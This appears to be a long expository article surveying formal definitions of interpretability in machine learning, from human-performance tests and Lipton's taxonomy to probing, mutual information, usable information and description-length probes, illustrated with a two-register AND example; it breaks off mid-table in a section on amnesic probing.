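# Formal definitions of interpretability in machine learning, and whether interpretability is the existence of information

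## What a definition of interpretability must do, and the ideas it draws on

In machine learning, interpretability is, loosely, the degree to which people can understand how a model works or why it gave a particular output. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition, though several have proposed mathematical ones. Some treat interpretability as a property of the model's form, and others as a relation between a model and a particular reader. *Information Science Principles of Machine Learning* (Xu, 2025) equates it with the existence of certain information.

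A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the outputs fit a body of data. The trained model then takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, runs a series of calculations on it and returns an output. The intermediate values make up its internal state. In a neural network, these include the activations of a layer, the list of numbers that one stage passes to the next. Anyone with access to the model can record all of these values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who study the brain can't do this, and yet the people who design a model's training procedure specify how it learns but not what it learns. An explanation, by contrast, is an object (a text, a set of input features, a rule) that somebody gives to a person to help them understand a model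 or one of its outputs.

### Why researchers want a formal definition

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They observed that researchers mostly judged it in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few non-zero weights, and then looked for the most accurate model in that class. Both methods rely on people recognising interpretability when they see it, which stops working when the models being compared are of different kinds. Without a common scale, nobody can say whether a model that uses very few input features is more interpretable than one that compares each new case with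 a few typical examples.

Design is another reason. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, complained that existing definitions give an engineer no guidance on what to build. Much of the same group made the gap easy to see a year later. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, wrote the task of training an interpretable model as

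minimise L(f(z; θ), y) over θ, such that f is "interpretable" for h.

Here f is the model, θ its parameters, z the input, y the correct answer, L the size of the error, and h the person or other entity meant to understand the model. Standard software can carry out the minimisation, but it cannot use the condition after the comma, which is an English phrase, until somebody replaces it with a formula.

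A definition must also support verification, because a regulator who demands interpretable models, or a company that claims to have built one, needs a criterion that an outsider can check. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) want a definition that supports checking models against safety standards and regulations.

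Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need interpretability mostly where they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. Nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail, for example, so people ask to see its reasoning. This makes it somewhat awkward to define interpretability formally, because a complete formal criterion for understanding may run into the same problem as one for safety. Murphy claimed in 2023 that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability will ever exist, a claim that Barbiero and colleagues quote and dispute.

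### Four tests

To serve these purposes, a definition should rule something out, specify for whom a model is interpretable, reflect what the model computes, and yield something people can measure.

A definition that every model meets cannot help anyone choose between models, build a better one or reject a false claim of interpretability. A definition by degrees must likewise give some possible model a low score. Yet Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle under their 2025 definition, and they rely on the choice of user to distinguish between cases.

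That makes it hard to avoid asking for whom a model is interpretable. Barbiero and colleagues note that a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and" can have clear grammar and meaning and still be impossible for any human to reason with. In their scheme, the definition has to name a reader, which may be an expert, a group of people, an idealised user or another AI system. By contrast, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats interpretability as primarily a feature of the model's form, independent of the data and of anybody's knowledge of the subject. But the same paper describes interpretability as concerning an ability to understand, so it still needs to specify whose ability to follow the form matters.

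Tracking what the model computes matters because two models can give the same output for every input while one relies on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut. Barez and colleagues take this as a reason to examine a model's internals. They also complain that evaluation in their field tends to reward explanations that persuade people over explanations that are faithful to the mechanism. This test is probably the most contestable of the four, because someone who only wants to predict a model's outputs may not care how the model produces them. A definition made for that person could reasonably ignore the internal state.

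An exact definition may still be impossible to use for measurement. Suppose it requires some condition to hold for every possible input. For images of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, which Barbiero and colleagues say is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is wrong, since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ and the usual estimate for the atoms is near 10⁸⁰. But checking every input is still impractical, because a computer that checked a billion images a second would need about 40 trillion years.

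### Entropy and mutual information

Several of the proposed definitions count in bits. The entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the values that X can take and p(x) is the probability of each. Entropy measures uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has 0, and a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time has about 0.81. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

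I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

It is zero when X and Y are independent, and it reaches H(X) when Y settles X completely.

Suppose now that someone computes a third variable Z from Y, perhaps with some added noise but without any further access to X. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

This is the data-processing inequality, the result that further processing cannot increase the information about X. One can prove it by counting the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two orders. Starting with Y gives I(X;Y) plus whatever Z adds once Y is known, which is zero. Starting with Z gives I(X;Z) plus whatever Y adds once Z is known, which is zero or more. The two totals are equal, so I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z). *Interpretive Efficiency* (2025) requires its score, which rates how well a chosen channel expresses the information that a task needs, to be consistent with this inequality.

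If Z is a one-to-one relabelling of Y, we can compute each from the other, so the inequality holds in both directions and I(X;Z) = I(X;Y). For example, translating a book into a cipher and keeping the key does not change the mutual information.

So when a property becomes easier to read at a later layer of a network, the network has rearranged the information it already had about the input rather than gained more. Researchers usually test for such properties with a probe, a small predictor trained to read a property off a model's internal state. Barez and colleagues describe 2016 to 2019 as the period when this work flourished and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain, but they urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. They also say that entropy and mutual information are highly useful for quantifying how a model encodes information but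 do not directly establish a causal mechanism.

### Formal systems and the two meanings of "interpretation"

Mathematical logic has its own notion of "interpretation", which differs from the one in machine learning. A formal system is a logical language with rules for building formulas and rules for deriving formulas from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) describes a typical logic in similar terms, as a language together with a deductive system, an account of meaning, or both. The derivations do not depend on what the symbols mean. Take three names a, b and y, a predicate One, and three formulas:

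- One(a)
- One(b)
- if One(a) and One(b), then One(y)

From these the rules yield One(y), though nobody has said what One stands for.

A logical interpretation supplies that by fixing a domain of objects and assigning an object to each name, a relation to each predicate and a function to each function symbol. For example, a and b could be two switches and y a lamp that lights only when both are on, with One read as "is on". Or a, b and y could be the numbers 4, 6 and 10, with One read as "is even". If both switches are on, all three formulas are true on either reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* calls a domain with such assignments a structure.

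"Interpretation" therefore has two easily confused meanings. In logic, it is an assignment that anyone may stipulate, and it is complete once stipulated, whether or not it helps anyone understand the formulas. Interpreting a machine-learning model means coming to understand it. A theorem about logical interpretations bears on people's understanding only if some further argument connects the two. Logicians also use "interpretability" as a technical term for a relation between two theories, which holds when one translates into the other in a suitable way. Barbiero and colleagues trace this notion to Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson in 1953 and remark that nobody has used such frameworks to drive research on interpretable AI.

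### The two-register example

A small example shows how mutual information applies to a model's internal state. The input is two independent fair bits, a and b, and the output is a AND b, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. Two models compute this output, each using a two-bit internal state called a register. Model A stores (a, b) and outputs the AND of the two stored bits. Model B stores (u, b), where u = a XOR b, which is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. It outputs b AND NOT u.

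| a | b | Model A stores | Model A outputs | Model B stores (u, b) | Model B outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |

The outputs agree in every row, so no test of behaviour can separate the models.

Each register has 1 bit of mutual information with a. Before looking at the register, a reader's uncertainty about a is H(a) = 1 bit. Model A's register contains a, so reading it removes all of that uncertainty. Model B's register contains u and b instead, but the reader can still recover a from them, because a = u XOR b. The invariance result gives the same answer, because the step from (a, b) to (u, b) is invertible.

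Single bits behave differently. In Model A the first stored bit alone carries the full bit about a. In Model B, suppose that a reader sees only u = 0. The table leaves two equally likely rows, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1, and u = 1 leaves the same split. So H(a|u) = 1 and I(a;u) = 0. The other stored bit is b, which is independent of a, so I(a;b) = 0 as well. Neither bit of Model B's register carries any information about a alone, and together they carry all of it. (For the output there is no such contrast. In both models each stored bit carries about 0.31 bits about the output, and the full register carries 0.81, which is all there is.)

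One could ask whether Models A and B are two models or one model under two descriptions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports, from the symmetry-based work of Barbiero and colleagues, the principle that if two internal descriptions are transformations of each other and give the same behaviour, any difference between the resulting explanations comes from the interpreter's choice of representation. The paper itself cautions that preferring descriptions people find natural can hide structure that affects behaviour. In the example, at least, the stored bits do differ. If an experimenter forces the first stored bit to 0, Model A outputs 0 whatever the input, while Model B outputs b.

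With two bits, a patient reader can find the recoding by trial, since a two-bit register has only 24 invertible recodings. A keyed version of the example removes that option. Let the input x be a string of n independent fair bits and the output any fixed function of x. Model A stores x. Model B stores K(x), where K is an invertible scrambling of n-bit strings that a secret key selects, as in a cipher. Model B's later steps undo K and then compute the same function, so the two models agree on every input. Because K is invertible, Model B's register carries n bits about x, as Model A's does. With n = 128 and a 128-bit key, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys to try, and cryptographers know of no practical shortcut for a good cipher, even when the reader has seen many inputs alongside their scrambled registers.

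The key is secret from a reader who has only the register. Model B needs the key to compute its output, so its parameters contain the key or something equivalent, and how well it is hidden from a reader who also has the parameters depends on how the builder wrote them. The mutual information is n bits under a probability distribution that treats K as a fixed part of the model. Under the distribution of a reader who doesn't know which scrambling the builder chose and considers every invertible one equally likely, a single register K(x) is independent of x, so the mutual information is zero.

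## Interpretability as what people can do with a model

How much a reader can learn from Model B's scrambled register depends on who the reader is and what they already know. One response is to define interpretability by what people can do. A model is then interpretable to the extent that people who have studied it, or an explanation of it, can do certain tasks, such as predicting its output for a new input or catching its mistakes.

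There is a fairly strong case for defining interpretability by what people can do with a model. People ask for interpretable models because someone has to act on the output. A doctor must decide whether to accept a diagnosis, and a rejected loan applicant must decide whether to contest the decision. If a model scored well on a formal measure but nobody who studied it got better at any such task, most researchers would presumably conclude that the measure was wrong. A low score would also be hard to take seriously if people could reliably predict and correct the model, except as a hint about tasks that nobody had tried. A test with people can also rule models out, since people can fail it, and whoever runs the test has to choose who takes it.

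Several definitions take this form or come close to it. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for understandable terms but don't specify what makes terms understandable. Miller (2019) equated interpretability with "how well a human could understand the decisions in the given context", as quoted in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020). In *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo wanted to help users build better mental models of complex data. They argued that users need to see both typical examples and "criticism", meaning what those examples fail to capture. Later writers commonly credit that paper with defining a model as interpretable to the degree that a person can consistently predict its results. This definition is easier to test than Miller's because an examiner can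 mark a prediction right or wrong.

### Lipton's taxonomy

Predicting a model's output, catching a mistake and contesting a decision are different tasks, and a model can suit one of them without suiting the others. Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. He mainly divided them into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from a trained model.

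Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts or to the way it learns. Lipton calls transparency of the whole model simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. (Researchers also use the word in a weaker sense, for how well a person can predict the output by any method.) What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. He also notes that a large model can require little work for a single prediction. For example, a full decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions has more than two million nodes, but a person needs only 20 comparisons to classify one case.

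Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. One node of a decision tree might stand for "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs fails this requirement. Even with familiar inputs, the explanation of a part can be fragile. In a linear model, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy. Kovalerchuk and colleagues add that weights depend on units. If an engineer switches a length from decimetres to metres, the weight on that input grows tenfold, so nobody can tell whether length matters more than a mass in kilograms by comparing their weights.

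Algorithmic transparency is about training. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. Lipton observed that nobody could guarantee this for deep neural networks.

Post-hoc explanations include written justifications, maps of the pixels that most influence an output, and similar past cases. They can be useful without revealing how the model works. Lipton remarks that if people are interpretable at all, it is in this sense, since they can give reasons for their decisions even though nobody can step through their brains. He also warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may end up with plausible but misleading ones, just as admissions officers' appeals to "leadership" or "originality" often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

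These properties conflict in practice. The common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks seems right for algorithmic transparency. But a linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and to match a network's accuracy it often needs engineered inputs that make it less decomposable. Lipton concluded that anyone who makes such a claim should first specify a definition. A definition based on human performance also needs to name the task, since how well people do with a model probably always depends on what they are using it for.

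### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real job, or part of it, with the model's help. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and the experimenters check whether the explanations help the doctors identify errors. An important baseline is how much human-written explanations help other people with the same task.

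Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that keep the essence of the real one, so that lay people can take part. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output, and say what must change for the model to give a different one. In binary forced choice, they pick the better of two explanations.

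Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers use a formal definition, such as a count of non-zero weights, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, and optimise it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, though they also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. On this account, researchers have to check a formal definition against people before they rely on it, and perhaps again for each kind of application.

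Calibration is difficult because experiments with people take time, money and ethical approval, and real tasks often need trained experts. This may be more than a machine-learning researcher can manage. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose letting the three levels inform one another. They imagine a table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and people's performance in the cells. Statistical methods could use this table to identify the factors that matter. Doshi-Velez and Kim guess that these include the user's expertise, the time available, and the number and form of "cognitive chunks", the units into which people group information. Simpler experiments could then examine one factor at a time. They admit that the table would be expensive to fill. Ten tasks, ten methods and 30 experts per cell, for example, would require 3,000 sessions.

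### Comprehensibility as a measured quantity

A definition can refer to people and still be exact. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, gave one for logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules that some learning systems produce. Their model was the school comprehension test, in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions about it. The comprehensibility of a program P for a population S is the mean accuracy with which people from S, after briefly studying P and without seeing it again, can use it to classify random new cases from its domain. In symbols,

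C(S, P) = the average, over people s in S, of Pr[A(s, x) = P(x)],

where x is a random case, P(x) is the program's answer and A(s, x) is the answer that person s gives after studying P. To clarify what "briefly" means, they also define the inspection time T(S, P), the mean time that people from S spend studying P before they apply it.

Take the rule "answer 1 if a and b are both 1, otherwise 0", with four equally likely inputs and an invented population of three people:

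| Person | Study time | Inputs (a, b) given the answer 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the rule | 10 s | (1,1) | 4/4 |
| Reads "both" as "either" | 20 s | (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 2/4 |
| Understands nothing and always answers 0 | 60 s | none | 3/4 |

Then C = (1 + 0.5 + 0.75)/3 = 0.75 and T = 30 seconds. The person who understood nothing scores higher than the one who misread a single word, because the answer for most inputs is 0. An accuracy figure therefore needs a baseline. For learned programs, Muggleton and colleagues define one as the accuracy of people who have studied only the training examples. If people who study the machine's program do better than that, they have learned something from it. Donald Michie proposed this in 1988 as the "ultra-strong" criterion for machine learning, and Muggleton and colleagues report that a learning system met it in a trial with students.

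Kovalerchuk and colleagues cite these definitions against the statement, in a book by Molnar, that interpretability has no mathematical definition. That is a fair reply, but the formula's value depends on what people do, so nobody can calculate it from the program alone. An engineer who wants to train a model for high comprehensibility can't test it on people at every step, and so needs a proxy. Muggleton and colleagues suggest inspection time, which is easier to measure than comprehension but still requires people. Their hypothesis is that people take longer over programs they don't understand. They also define textual complexity, a count of the symbols and variables in the program, which a computer can calculate by itself.

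The choice of population can matter a good deal. In a pilot at Imperial College London, 13 of 16 computer science students answered every question about four programs correctly, whereas 78 cognitive science students in Osnabrück, who had a weaker background in the programming language, averaged about 4.2 right answers out of 7 on the hardest of the four. (The pilot was on paper and the main study online, so this is not a controlled comparison.)

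Some writers conclude that interpretability is subjective. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, ties it to a person's capacity to understand a model's decision process from the model alone, and calls it an opinion on which two judges may differ completely. This seems too strong for measured performance, because two pupils can get different marks on a comprehension test without the marks being matters of opinion. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, similarly argue that people differ in the questions they ask and the qualities they value, but that it is an objective fact whether somebody has properly addressed a given aspect of interpretability. Still, a result measured with students may not hold for doctors or regulators.

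### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

People can also feel that they understand a model when they don't. Beisbart and Räz, who review the philosophical literature, propose to explain both interpretability and explainability in terms of understanding, but they distinguish understanding from the feeling of understanding. Hindsight and overconfidence strongly influence that feeling, which makes it a poor guide to whether an explanation is good. This is a serious problem for evaluations that ask people what they prefer, including the binary forced choice, but much less of a problem for tests of performance. Some philosophers hold that understanding consists partly in abilities, such as drawing correct conclusions about what would happen if things were different. An examiner can check those conclusions and find the mistakes an overconfident person makes.

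False explanations are harder to deal with, because they can still help people perform well. Beisbart and Räz describe a dilemma for deep networks, in which a true account of how the network works is too complicated to use and a usable account is false. They suggest requiring explanations to be true but letting understanding rest on simplified models, perhaps only if the people who use these models know where they are wrong. They concede that philosophers disagree about this.

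Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) is a more radical challenge. As Beisbart and Räz report her argument, people can state the goals of interpretability, such as justifying a model or finding its biases, without mentioning interpretability, so they should pursue those goals directly. Definitions based on performance seem especially vulnerable to this argument. If interpretability just means that doctors catch more errors, researchers could count those errors and drop the word. Beisbart and Räz answer that interpretability may be valuable in itself, and that it may be a useful all-purpose means, like money. The second answer is more persuasive, because people who ask to see a model's reasoning often can't list in advance the faults they are looking for.

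People may also perform differently on tests of interpretability and explainability. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* describes the first as a grasp of the model's structure and the second as the ability to connect that structure with knowledge of the subject. For instance, astrophysicists describe the density of dark matter halos with empirical formulas. They know how each parameter changes the curve but not why the curve has its shape, so they would pass a test of forward simulation but fail a test of the underlying physics. In this scheme, interpretation has to come before explanation. Erasmus and colleagues, whose view Beisbart and Räz discuss, reverse this order. They hold that a network's output already has an explanation, such as a causal one, and that interpretation makes it easier to understand. Beisbart and Räz find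 this rather stipulative, since computer scientists who work on interpretability usually have no explanation to interpret.

### Models A and B

In the two-register example, the score depends on what people have to predict. Suppose they see an input and must give the output. The explanation "the output is 1 only when both bits are 1" is correct for both models, so people who study it will do equally well on each. If they study each model's own procedure instead, Model A's formula, "a AND b", has three symbols and Model B's, "b AND NOT (a XOR b)", has six, so Model B should take longer to inspect, at least for people who don't notice that the formulas are equivalent. The gap is much larger in the keyed version. Hardly anybody could work through a modern cipher by hand in reasonable time, so Model B fails Lipton's strict version of simulatability even when the function it computes is trivial.

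Suppose that people see only the register and must say what a was. Someone who assumes that the first stored bit is a will always be right about Model A. For Model B, they will be right for two of the four inputs, which is chance accuracy, because the mutual information between a and u is zero. Telling them to "flip the first bit if the second is 1" raises their accuracy on Model B to 100%. The 50% result therefore depends as much on what people were told as on the model.

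The example also shows that people can believe a false explanation and still get a perfect score on a test of forward simulation. Suppose an experimenter tells people that Model B stores a and b and outputs their AND. This is false, but everyone who believes it will predict every output correctly. To expose the error, the experimenter has to ask about the internal state, for example what Model B outputs when someone forces its first stored bit to 0. People who believe the false explanation will always answer 0, but the right answer is b, so they will be wrong for half of the inputs.

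## Interpretability as information a limited reader can extract

In the two-register example, how well people could read *a* from Model B depended on what they had been told. We can replace the person with a set of simple predictors, which also have limited abilities but whose performance a computer can measure. A model is then interpretable with respect to a property to the extent that these predictors can recover the property from the model's internal state.

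### Probing and mutual information

Researchers trained probes on language models well before they had a theory of what probes measure. In a typical study, they run sentences through a model, record the activations for each word and train a probe to predict, say, whether the word is a noun or a verb. If the probe does well on new sentences, they conclude that the activations encode parts of speech.

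In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether such a probe reads the property off the activations or learns the task itself. They also trained each probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary has a fixed tag drawn at random from 45 parts of speech, so "run" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

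They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones correctly, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's extra 0.1 points on the real tags may therefore come from its greater ability to memorise. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

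Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between reading a property and learning the task. They treat probing as a way to estimate I(T;R), the mutual information between a property T and a representation R. A probe q assigns probabilities to the values of T for each value of R. Its average cost in bits, H_q(T|R), cannot be lower than the true conditional entropy H(T|R), so

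H(T) − H_q(T|R) ≤ I(T;R).

The gap between the two sides is the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. A more accurate probe narrows it, so on this account researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complicated. Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity because the ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table, and they see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the related premise that activations can't help with random labels. Its probe, which prompts the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked like the least selective of those compared, although another comparison in the same paper had suggested the opposite.

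By the data-processing inequality, a model's activations hold no more information about the grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, which Pimentel and colleagues consider a mild assumption, the activations hold exactly as much. A perfect probe would then teach researchers about English but nothing about the model, which is an awkward result for the mutual-information view.

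Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show that real probes are imperfect. They trained deep probes on BERT, another language model from 2018, in 11 languages and compared it with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and to 0.39 with fastText. In Turkish, it fell from 3.03 bits to 0.23 with fastText but only to 0.36 with BERT. The Turkish result would be impossible with perfect probes, because under the same assumption BERT's activations determine the word and hence its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the result to limited training data, and urged researchers to define "ease of extraction" instead of arguing about the size of probes.

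Mutual information is therefore a poor definition of interpretability. Every model whose internal state determines its input gets the same score, including the version of Model B that scrambles its register with a secret key.

### Usable information

A definition of ease of extraction appeared in the same year. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a limited set of predictors, which they call a predictive family and write as V. (Yilun Xu, the first author, is not the Jianfeng Xu who equates interpretability with the existence of information.) Each predictor f takes either a value x or a blank, written ∅, and returns a probability distribution over the possible values of Y. The uncertainty that remains for the family is the lowest average cost that its members can reach or approach:

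H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)],

H_V(Y|∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](y)].

The usable information from X to Y is the difference that seeing X makes:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

Xu and colleagues require the family V to satisfy a condition called "optional ignorance". If some predictor in V can output a distribution P, then V must also contain a predictor that outputs P regardless of its input. Access to X therefore cannot make the best available prediction worse, so usable information cannot be negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For a family of linear predictors with Gaussian errors, it equals the share of variance explained in an ordinary regression, multiplied by the total variance.

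Processing data can increase its usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with any label as its decryption. A program that classifies English text gets almost no information about the label from the encrypted version, but a lot from the decrypted one.

The data-processing inequality can fail when the family of predictors is limited. Let t be a processing step and f the best predictor of Y from t(X). Someone who has only X could predict Y equally well by computing t and then applying f. An unlimited family always contains this combined predictor, so processing brings no gain. A limited family may contain f but not the combination, in which case processing can improve its predictions. Xu and colleagues think deep networks do this when they turn pixels into features that a simple classifier can use.

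Usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. If a function is easy to compute but hard to invert, its input has much usable information about its output, while the output has little about the input. Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for high-dimensional data. Xu and colleagues prove that for a family of predictors of limited complexity, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

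Xu and colleagues used their measure to infer networks of dependence between variables and to learn fair representations, not to define interpretability. It becomes a definition of interpretability once someone chooses a property that matters and a predictive family to represent the intended reader.

### What a logistic readout gets from Models A and B

Suppose the family is the logistic readouts and the property is the input bit a. A logistic readout takes the two stored bits r₁ and r₂, computes a score z = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + c, and assigns a = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When w₁ = w₂ = 0, its output doesn't depend on the stored bits, so the family satisfies optional ignorance, provided that a readout can also output any such constant on a blank input. Since a is a fair bit, the best prediction from a blank input is probability one half, which has an expected log loss of 1 bit, so H_V(a|∅)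 = 1.

Model A stores (a, b). With w₁ = 2k, w₂ = 0 and c = −k, the score is k when a = 1 and −k when a = 0, so the log loss is log₂(1 + e^(−k)) in every case. This approaches zero as k grows, so H_V is 0 and the usable information is 1 bit.

Model B stores (u, b), where u = a XOR b. Its four register values are equally likely:

| Register (u, b) | a | Score z |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | c |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c |
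| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ + c |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ + c |

The two scores for a = 0 have the same average as the two for a = 1, m = c + (w₁ + w₂)/2. The log loss on a row with score z is s(z) when a = 0 and s(−z) when a = 1, where s(z) = log₂(1 + e^z). Because s is convex, the average of its values at two points is never below its value at the midpoint. So the average loss is at least s(m) over the rows with a = 0, and at least s(−m) over the rows with a = 1. Over all four rows it is at least ½[s(m) + s(−m)], which by convexity is at least s(0) = 1 bit. Always predicting one half gives a loss of exactly 1 bit, so no logistic readout can do better. The usable information about a is therefore zero, although the mutual information is 1 bit.

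Zero usable information doesn't imply that every readout in the family has chance accuracy. A readout that guesses a = 1 unless both stored bits are 0 is right in three rows out of four, but its score adds a separate contribution from each bit, which constrains the probabilities it can give. If the score is −1 in the first row and 1 in the last two, it must be 3 in the second. The readout then gives the right answer a probability of 73% in three rows and the wrong answer 95% in the other, for an average log loss of 1.44 bits.

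If a later step replaces u with u XOR b, the register becomes (a, b), and the usable information about a rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. The comparison between models also depends on which property the reader wants to know, so "Model A is more interpretable than Model B" is incomplete unless it names that property. For u instead of a, the results reverse, with 1 bit usable from Model B and none from Model A. For the output, both models provide 0.81 usable bits, because a logistic readout can compute both "a AND b" and "b AND NOT u" as closely as one likes.

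### The cost of finding the right predictor

Usable information measures how well the best member of a family does, but it doesn't measure how hard that member is to identify. The version of Model B with a secret key shows this gap in the definition. Suppose the family contains every program that runs within a second on a laptop. One of these programs has the key written into it and can unscramble the register. The infimum is taken over the whole family, including this program, so the usable information about x is all n bits, even though nobody without the key could find the program.

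Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include this effort in the measure. They imagine that Alice has a set of representations with their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they already share a probe, each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. Bob doesn't have the probe yet, so Voita and Titov describe two codes that work without it. In the variational code, Alice also sends the probe's weights, which add to the total number of bits, but weights that needn't be exact take fewer bits. In the online code, she sends a small block of labels uncompressed, both of them train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to compress the next, larger block. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels. A property that a probe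 can learn from few examples therefore has a short code.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real and random tags on ELMo, with these results for a probe with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
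| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, which would suggest that the activations encode the random tags better. Code length ranks the tasks more sensibly, because the probe needed far more data to learn the random tags. Accuracy ranked the tasks wrongly at layer 0 for eight of ten probe designs, and code length for none. Code length also distinguished trained models from untrained ones more clearly. On another part-of-speech dataset, probe accuracy was 97.8% on the first layer of the trained ELMo and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors, but the online code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

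The variational and online codes agreed in these experiments, and Voita and Titov conclude that both measure the strength of the regularity in the data. In the keyed example, the two codes can have very different lengths. Suppose Alice knows the key and wants to send Bob the first bit of x for a million inputs to Model B. If she may send a program, as in the variational code, she sends the 128-bit key and a short cipher program, and Bob can work out all the labels. In the online code, Bob has to learn from examples and can't find the key that way, so the labels take about a million bits. With Model A, he soon learns which stored bit to copy. The online code seems closer to the situation of a researcher who has a model's recorded activations and no other help.

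### Information that is present but unused

Suppose an engineer adds a third bit to Model B's register, a plain copy of the bit a that no later step uses. The usable information about a rises from 0 to 1 bit, but the model computes its output exactly as before. A probe can therefore succeed whether it finds a spare copy like this one or information the output depends on. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change the internal state and see whether the output changes.

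In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from the activations, then used a projection to delete the directions the probe relied on. They trained another probe on what was left, deleted its directions too, and continued until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT's last step could still predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT got about 94% of the words right, which is high because in this experiment it had already seen the word it had to predict.

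| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the commonest label) | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
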